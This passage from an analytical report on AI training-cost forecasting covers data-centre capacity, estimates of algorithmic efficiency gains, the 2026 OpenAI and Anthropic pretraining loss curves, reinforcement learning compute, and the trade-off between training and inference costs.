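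Training runs can use far less energy than the largest sites could supply. The largest sites in 2026 are approaching 1 GW. Running one at full power for 8.6 months, the longest run that Epoch considers worthwhile, would use about 6.3 million MWh, or 17 to 23 times the estimate for Grok 4.

No known run comes near that. Colossus 2, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle repeat Grok 4's training in a week. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it only 37 to 62 hours at 30 to 50% utilisation. In practice, coordinating so many chips would slow both runs, but a site this large clearly has capacity for much more than training one model.

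Companies deliberately build sites with more capacity than a training run may need. According to EPRI, a 2 GW campus planned by Amazon and Anthropic could support a single enormous run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or for serving customers if nobody needs a run that large. A site also keeps drawing power after a run ends, since its chips are too expensive to leave idle. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of the AI industry's power. Treating a gigawatt site's full capacity for a year as the energy used to train one model would give 8.8 million MWh, at least 24 times the estimate for Grok 4.

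A run can also use more than one site, so the opposite mistake is possible. Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas. Epoch AI has outlined how a 10 GW run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

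## How better algorithms change the compute a model needs

The compute a model needs depends on the developer's methods and data, though the size of the data centre limits how much the developer can use. Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute it takes to reach a given capability. If it improves threefold in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute needed a year earlier.

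Better algorithms lower the cost of matching an older model's performance, but they lower the cost of the next frontier model only if its developer keeps the savings instead of training a larger model.

### Where the saving goes

Researchers separate the two effects with a quantity called effective compute. An article on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the usual definition:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

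The gain from better algorithms is relative to an earlier set of methods, so effective compute is the compute those methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model.

Suppose a developer spent $150 million last year on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its methods have since become three times as efficient. At unchanged hardware prices, it has several options:

| Response | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Cost |
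| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match last year's model | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | $50 million |
| Repeat last year's budget | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $150 million |
| Aim for ten times the effective compute | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | $500 million |
| Increase training compute fivefold, as on the usual trend | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | $750 million |

The efficiency gain is the same in every row, but the cost ranges from a third to five times last year's. For the developer in the third row, ten times the effective compute would have cost $1.5 billion with the old methods. The new methods save $1 billion of that, but the developer still spends more than three times as much as last year.

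OpenAI's step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 resembled the last row. If efficiency improved threefold a year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-3 in 2023 with about 1/22 of the original compute. Instead, it trained GPT-4 with 68 times GPT-3's compute, which at that rate raised effective compute about 1,500-fold (68 × 22).

Cost trends based on past models already reflect how developers used the savings from better algorithms. A forecaster who divides Epoch's growth rate of 3.5 times a year by three to allow for better algorithms therefore deducts savings that developers did not keep. Applied to a cost of $80 million for GPT-4 at rental prices, the adjusted rate of about 1.17 times a year gives $114 million for Grok 4, less than a quarter of the estimated $490 million.

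The cost identity shows when the efficiency rate does matter:

growth in cost = growth in effective compute ÷ (growth in algorithmic efficiency × growth in price-performance)

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Dividing 15 by 3, and then by 1.49 for better hardware, gives cost growth of 3.4 times a year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives the same result, because the efficiency term cancels out. Efficiency stays in the calculation only if the forecaster starts from a target capability, such as doing a certain job, and works back to the compute needed.

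### What public models suggest about the rate

To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from existing models, analysts need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often withhold the training compute. Capability is hard to track over long periods because models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks.

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Often only a few models qualify, and the article in Epoch AI's newsletter mentions lines that imply absurd gains, such as 30,000 times a year.

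The alternative is to fit one equation, linking compute, capability and date, to all the models at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that pretraining became about 3 times as efficient each year up to 2023. This method uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. One version falsely assumes that every lab has equally good methods on any given date. According to Epoch AI's article, Parker Whitfill argued that this could distort the estimated rate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

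Because benchmarks have a short useful life, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a single numerical scale, which lets analysts compare two models that never took the same test. The paper estimates an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year, twice the 2024 figure. Part of the difference may come from what the two studies measured, since benchmark scores also reflect training after pretraining.

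Comparing just two models gives a similar range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Given how MMLU scores rise with compute, the improvement implies that training became 2 to 5 times more compute-efficient each year.

Estimates are much higher for models that catch up with an earlier leader. An analysis from December 2025 grouped models into capability bands and found that the compute needed to reach a band fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Critics objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used extra compute to make up for weaker methods. When a later model matches one of these using ordinary methods, the fall looks very large. The analyst replied that the compute needed also fell 16- to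 26-fold a year in bands without these models.

That reply supports the lower end of the range better than the upper end. Even the lower figures may overstate the improvement in training methods, because newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions, been trained to do well on benchmarks, or learned to reason at length.

A follower's costs depend partly on how inefficiently the leader trained its model. A company that sets out to match Grok 3 may save money both because methods have improved since and because xAI used more compute than it needed. It would save less by matching a model whose developer had wasted no compute, so the catch-up rate depends on which model the follower is trying to match.

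### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Researchers can avoid relying on other people's compute figures by training old and new designs side by side. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

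These two points imply that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute, gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of this gain came from the switch to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which matter more in larger runs. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined added little.

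If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, there may be no constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress to find. If nobody invented anything after the Transformer but developers kept multiplying training compute by 5 each year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would double every year. An analyst comparing new models with old ones would record that doubling as algorithmic progress. If compute grew only 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of the chip supply, the analyst would record progress of 1.5 times a year. If compute stopped growing, the analyst would record no progress.

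A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow therefore can't safely assume that efficiency will keep improving at the old rate. They would overestimate how capable future models will be for their compute and underestimate the cost of reaching any given capability.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. They used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below 10²³, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. The advantage could level off well before the scale of a frontier model.

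Scale affects the measured gain from better algorithms less when the measurements are close together. Davidson (2026) shows this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. When the company uses the new methods at the 2025 scale, it gets a model that would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old ones, a gain of only 2.5 times.

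The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the extra compute, and is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. A comparison that goes back to the LSTM spans many orders of magnitude of compute. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation. If so, the rumoured figure suits a forecast in which compute keeps growing as it has, but would be somewhat too high for one in which it doesn't.

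A method that saves a large share of the compute at 10²⁶ FLOP may save only a small share at 10²⁴, so a company that trains smaller models can't count on getting the same efficiency gains as frontier developers.

### How much comes from better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

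The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. This is lower than most estimates from public models, possibly because the experiments were small. Patel and Han argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, and small experiments can't show that. Data quality may also make less difference to a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

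If better data is behind much of the gain, some of the saving on chips is offset by spending on data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Estimates of training cost that cover only hardware and energy omit that spending, so they make newer models look cheaper than they were.

A follower can also save compute by distilling a leader's model, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. But Google had to train BERT first, so these savings are little help in predicting what a new frontier model will cost.

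The table puts the estimates together.

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with methods and data from 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Two models with equal compute, on one test | 2–5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models up to 2023 | about 3 |
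| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks on a common scale | about 6 |
| Catch-up analysis, December 2025 | Compute needed to reach each band of capability | 16–60 |

The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which is higher than the estimates in all but the last row. It includes training after the pretraining stage, which the existing estimates don't fully capture. The article also gives a reason to doubt a rate this high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are not all that different.

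### OpenAI's loss curve and the break in 2026

People outside the frontier developers produced all of these estimates. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He published the figures to argue that developers should use loss as a shared measure in their safety standards.

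At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-4.5's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 42%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Other fits give an acceleration of between fourfold and tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet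 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

OpenAI's chart doesn't include compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sevenfold faster fall in loss came from better algorithms and how much from larger runs. Suppose that reaching a new model's loss with GPT-4.5's methods would have taken 100 times GPT-4.5's compute. If OpenAI used 50 times the compute, its methods became twice as efficient. If it used 5 times the compute, they became 20 times as efficient. The loss is the same in both cases, but the first run would cost ten times as much. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is what a cost forecaster needs.

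In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require research to have sped up. For about two years, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and scaled up with compute it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

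gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to have proved it. If it is right, the steep line describes a backlog, and extending it would be a mistake. Averaged over the whole period, METR's two lines imply a fall of about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent pace.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December in response to Pachocki, fits this account fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR found, in an update, that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. A company that never stalled would have had a smaller backlog to release. But the two companies used different test texts, so their curves can't be compared directly, and some acceleration at both would also fit a real speedup in research.

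Some of the break could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the flat part of the curve but could hardly affect the drop two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. The blog post doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.

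Ord also points out that newer models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against this worry. He measured loss on code, web text and other material for 19 models whose weights anyone can download, and loss related to capability in much the same way whichever text he used, though OpenAI's models may behave differently.

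### Loss and capability

The efficiency of reaching a given loss also differs from the efficiency of reaching a given capability. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but there was little difference in their loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the further example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, whose effect pretraining loss does not measure.

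Ivanov's data suggest that a forecaster who looks only at loss would miss about half of the improvement in models' capabilities, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. Among his 19 models, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. A METR note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output before 2026 and more from pretraining since, capability could have risen steadily while loss first stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, but it shows that a sudden change in loss needn't mean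 a sudden change in the compute required for a given capability.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and Anthropic's many 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP support this claim. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies with known figures. A developer can keep its final run at the same size and reinvest the savings in research, so its total spending keeps growing while the cost of the final run stays flat.

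The pace could also change again soon. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### Which way cost forecasts err

The table shows how much the efficiency rate affects costs two years after the $150 million run, assuming hardware price-performance improves by 1.49 times a year. The middle column is for a follower that wants to match the old model, and the last column is for a leader that wants 100 times the old model's effective compute.

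| Efficiency gain per year | Matching the old model | 100 times its effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $17 million | $1.7 billion |
| 3 | $7.5 million | $750 million |
| 6 | $1.9 million | $190 million |
| 10 | $680,000 | $68 million |
| 50 | $27,000 | $2.7 million |

The bottom row is hard to believe, partly because gains that depend on scale would shrink as the training run got smaller. But even annual efficiency gains of 2 times and 10 times lead to costs that differ 25-fold after two years.

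Any forecast that ignores better algorithms will overestimate the cost of matching an existing model, and the overestimate grows every year. DeepSeek-V3, for example, came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used less than a sixth of the training compute. If V3 was at least as capable, training efficiency improved at least 2.8-fold per year between the two developers' models.

Forecasts of frontier training costs can be too low or too high. If developers increase training compute 5 times a year regardless of efficiency gains, the next run in this example costs $1.7 billion in every row of the table, and a forecaster who subtracts algorithmic gains will predict too low a cost, as would have happened with Grok 4. If developers use only enough compute to reach a certain capability, a forecaster who extends the compute trend will predict too high a cost, as with most of Anthropic's models in 2026.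 Forecasters could not have known in advance which error to guard against, even with a better estimate of the efficiency rate, because that depended on how developers used their savings.

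## How reinforcement learning and inference move spending outside the pretraining run

Until late 2024, almost all of a language model's training compute went into pretraining, so a multiplier fitted to pretraining also worked for the whole final run. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. Developers could then also improve a model's capability by doing much more reinforcement learning, which adds to the training cost, or by letting the finished model write more reasoning for each answer, which adds to the cost of every use.

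### Better scores with the same pretraining

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure is the clearest evidence that capability can rise while pretraining stays the same. 机器之心 reports the pretraining losses Kaplan published, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds the scores Epoch AI calculated for the same models.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
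| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

The three Claude models have nearly the same loss, but the last scores more than ten points above the first. GPT-4.5 scores clearly below o3 despite having a clearly better loss. Their 90% intervals on Epoch's index don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

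The two routes also used very different amounts of training compute. GPT-4.5 took perhaps ten times as much as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher on Epoch's index. o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this gain to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute.

But some of the reasoning models' gain came from using more compute on each answer. Epoch tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning and o3 at its high setting, whereas GPT-4.5 answers without a long chain of reasoning.

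Reasoning models may not explain all of the faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch says only that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks. The model writes several attempts at each, the program grades them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 rounds of 64 problems, with eight attempts at each problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, it wrote around 460 million tokens.

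Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has 37 billion active parameters and wrote roughly 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, so:

8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This agrees with Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which estimates 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a cost of about $1 million. Outsiders have few other figures.

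| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Relative to the base model's pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | about 2.5 × 10²⁶ | about 100% |

The Grok 4 row divides Epoch's total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because a chart in xAI's launch video seems to show equal amounts of each. The first two rows are weak evidence about frontier models. Before reinforcement learning, Microsoft trained its model on reasoning examples written by o3-mini, and Nvidia trained its model on examples written by R1, so both companies could skip much of the work that the leaders had to do.

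Reinforcement learning compute grew much faster than pretraining compute ever had. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and the two models came out four months apart. At that pace, it would have grown a thousandfold in a year. The tenfold increase was affordable because the starting amount was so small. The next table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total if pretraining stays the same size.

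| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
| --- | --- |
| 1% → 10% | 1.09× |
| 10% → 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% → 1,000% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% → 10,000% | 9.2× |

A pretraining multiplier would therefore have caused almost no error in the total at first, but by Grok 4 it would have left out half of the training compute. Grok 4 was close to the trend of compute growing 4 times a year only if its reinforcement learning is counted. If its compute was split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining used about 12 times GPT-4's total training compute, which is growth of only 2.9 times a year.

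Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the compute used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. It predicted that growth would then have to slow to about 4 times a year, the rate for training compute overall, so that a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four. xAI's chart suggests that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had already caught up by July 2025.

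Epoch also gave reasons why growth might stall sooner. Developers need problems that are hard, varied and checkable, and they may have to run many experiments to find out which ones help. Anthropic now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心, and someone has to build and check each one.

SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* predicted that companies would spend many more billions of dollars on reinforcement learning than they had on pretraining. Anthropic can't have spent close to that much on the final runs of most of its 2026 models. Those runs used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for both stages together, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $91 million to $453 million at the rental prices discussed earlier.

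### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that developers had made cheap gains that they could not repeat. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's score on AIME, a difficult maths competition, as compute rises a hundredfold. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when the extra compute went into reasoning for each answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when it went into reinforcement learning.

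At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times more reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times more reasoning per answer.

Ord compares this with pretraining using two older estimates, from 2021 and 2023, that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Training compute grew roughly a hundredfold from one early GPT model to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching such a step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord thinks developers had already made an increase of about that size by November 2025, while no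 more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

The conversion to GPT steps is the weakest part of the argument. It combines a slope from one maths exam with two exchange rates that predate reasoning models, one of which came from board games. Ord acknowledges that OpenAI has not published reinforcement learning curves for other tests, so he checks his rule indirectly. o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of o3's. He would expect this if OpenAI used ten times more reinforcement learning for each new model, but for GPT-5 that increase is a guess.

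The poor slope may also have a cause that developers can fix. During R1's training, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If attempts get longer in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart, even if the model learned as much from each step as before. A developer that kept attempts short might get more improvement from the same compute.

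A different objection is that reinforcement learning raises the level of performance at which longer reasoning stops helping. An older model can fail at a task however long it works, in which case extra inference can't substitute for more training. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made long reasoning useful, but stresses that users still have to pay for that reasoning every time.

Good public research could settle some of this, but there is little of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a blog post about a paper of the same name, calls the paper the first structured attempt at a method for scaling reinforcement learning. It says earlier work often produced conflicting findings because training frameworks differed in many small ways.

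Evidence since Ord wrote is mixed for his view. Anthropic's pretraining loss barely moved between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, from 0.250 to 0.248, but the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Training after pretraining therefore probably still produced large gains, although Anthropic has not said how much compute it used. Ord also worried more generally that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, partly because pretraining had stalled. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026 than it did before.

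That recovery is also evidence against the opposite extreme, the view that frontier capability no longer needs massive pretraining spending. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) takes GPT-5 as proof of that view because it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. One model can show that a cheaper route existed in 2025, but not that it will stay the best one. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. If he is right, developers will keep paying for both and shift spending toward whichever currently improves models more per dollar.

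### Trading training compute for inference

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. In his comparison of Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, however, most of the improvement came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. A forecaster tracking only training costs would have seen almost no change, even though the cost of an answer at full capability rose about thirtyfold.

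The exchange rate helps predict when a developer will pay for more training. By Ord's rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning lets a model get the same results with a third of the reasoning. If a developer spends R on reinforcement learning and I on serving the model, the tenfold increase costs an extra 9R and saves two thirds of I. This saves money overall if I is more than about 13.5 times R.

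For a model like R1, with R at $1 million, serving costs only have to exceed $13.5 million. If R for Grok 4 is half of the estimated $490 million rental price, or $245 million, serving costs would have to exceed $3.3 billion, and few models are used that much. OpenAI might have passed that threshold in 2025, when about half of its $16 billion of compute spending went to serving users, but that figure covered all its models. Developers may also prefer to keep the longer reasoning and sell better answers, which would save them nothing.

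### Lifetime cost

The quantity that developers are trading off here is the cost of a model over its whole life:

lifetime cost = training cost + queries × cost per query

Suppose a developer can choose between two models of equal capability. The large one has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The small one has half the parameters and, by assumption, needs three times as much text to catch up. Their pretraining compute is:

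large: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

small: 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, the large model costs $67 million to train and the small one $100 million. Each query produces 5,000 tokens, and each token takes two operations per active parameter. Utilisation is usually lower when a model generates tokens one at a time, because the chips sit idle for longer while data arrives from memory. At 10% utilisation, a query costs 2.2 cents on the large model and 1.1 cents on the small one.

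| Queries over the model's life | Large model | Small, longer-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | $89 million | $111 million |
| 3 billion | $133 million | $133 million |
| 10 billion | $289 million | $211 million |

A service with 100 million queries a day reaches the break-even point in a month. After 10 billion queries, the small model is 27% cheaper overall, though its training run cost 50% more. If the model reasons 30 times longer for each answer, the service reaches the break-even point after 100 million queries, or one day.

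Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for the small model because the model also has to generate many attempts during training, and each of its tokens costs half as much as the large model's.

The trade can also go the other way for a model that few people use. At the older exchange rate, a developer could cut the large model's training compute a hundredfold and make up for it with a thousand times more inference compute per query. The developer would save $66 million on training, but each query would cost about $22 instead of 2.2 cents. This saves money overall only if the model handles fewer than about 3 million queries in total.

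Using a per-generation multiplier to interpret both choices would be misleading, because the small model's $100 million run would look like growth in cost and the $0.7 million run for the model that reasons heavily like a collapse.

### What an agent's work costs

The example uses one cost per query, but real costs vary widely even for a single model. Many models now let the user choose how much effort the model puts into a task. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports what Claude Opus 5.5 cost per task at different effort levels. Noeri sells specialised models that compete with Opus, so it has an interest in making Opus look expensive.

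| Test | Lowest effort | Highest effort tested | Increase in cost | Gain in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 52.1% at $0.13 | 55.4% at $0.52 | 3.9× | 3.3 points |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 29.1% at $0.07 | 35.8% at $0.39 | 5.3× | 6.7 points |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 16.3% at $2.35 | 18.5% at $6.40 | 2.7× | 2.2 points |

Opus 5.5 costs 88 times as much in the most expensive legal task setting as in the cheapest office one. A forecaster therefore has to choose the type of work and the effort level before looking up its cost per query.

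The extra effort raised scores much less here than in Ord's maths examples. A slope of 60 points per hundredfold increase would predict gains of about 18, 22 and 13 points. Only the PRBench gain is about twice its statistical error, and the other two could be chance. Maths competitions may suit long reasoning better than professional work does, in which case a slope measured on one is a poor guide to the other.

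These are customer prices, which include Anthropic's margin. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute, including training. If that ratio applies to legal tasks, a $6.40 task used at most about $3 of compute. Between 30 million and 150 million such tasks would then cost as much as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Cheaper results, longer tasks

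The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes times the cost per token, and both tend to fall for a fixed result. By Ord's comparisons, o3 needed a third of o1's tokens and GPT-5 a third of o3's, so the reasoning needed for a given score fell about ninefold in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5. The ninefold figure is rough because the two comparisons used different tests.

Switching to another model can save even more. On PRBench, Noeri's specialised version of the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.4% at about 2 cents a task. Opus 5.5 at its highest tested effort scored 55.4% at 52 cents, 24 times as much. The 2 cents presumably excludes what Noeri spent on specialising the model, which a customer would have to spread over enough tasks to make the switch worthwhile.

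But people give new models longer tasks than they gave the old ones. If an agent uses 30 times as many tokens to do a longer job and each token costs a tenth as much as before, the job costs three times as much. A customer's total bill can therefore rise even though the work it did last year has become much cheaper.

Customers' willingness to pay limits this growth. A $20 monthly subscription brings in about 67 cents a day, so a developer can't give subscribers a thousand times more reasoning per answer unless its cost per token falls nearly as much. Businesses can pay more where the work is valuable, but even there, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Their benchmark deliberately covers fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design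 and trading. Spending per task may therefore keep growing quickly in those fields while ordinary users move to cheaper models.

### What a multiplier has to count

A hypothetical developer spent $100 million on pretraining its old model and $1 million on reinforcement learning, and the model then answered 10 billion queries at 1 cent each. For its new model, the developer spends $100 million on pretraining and another $100 million on reinforcement learning. Each answer from the new model uses 30 times as many tokens at a tenth of the cost per token, so it costs 3 cents.

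| What the multiplier counts | Old model | New model | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | $100 million | $100 million | 1.0 |
| Final training run | $101 million | $200 million | 2.0 |
| Lifetime cost, with the same number of queries | $201 million | $500 million | 2.5 |
| Lifetime cost, with three times as many queries | $201 million | $1.1 billion | 5.5 |

A forecast of training cost needs at least the second row. As long as reinforcement learning is much smaller than pretraining or growing much faster, the forecaster should project the two separately and add them, because a single growth rate fitted to their sum will change as their shares change. To forecast what a capability costs to use, the forecaster also has to specify the task, the required score and the effort level. The last row depends on how many customers the developer attracts, which trends in training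 compute can't predict.

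## How past forecasts turned out and how errors grow with the horizon

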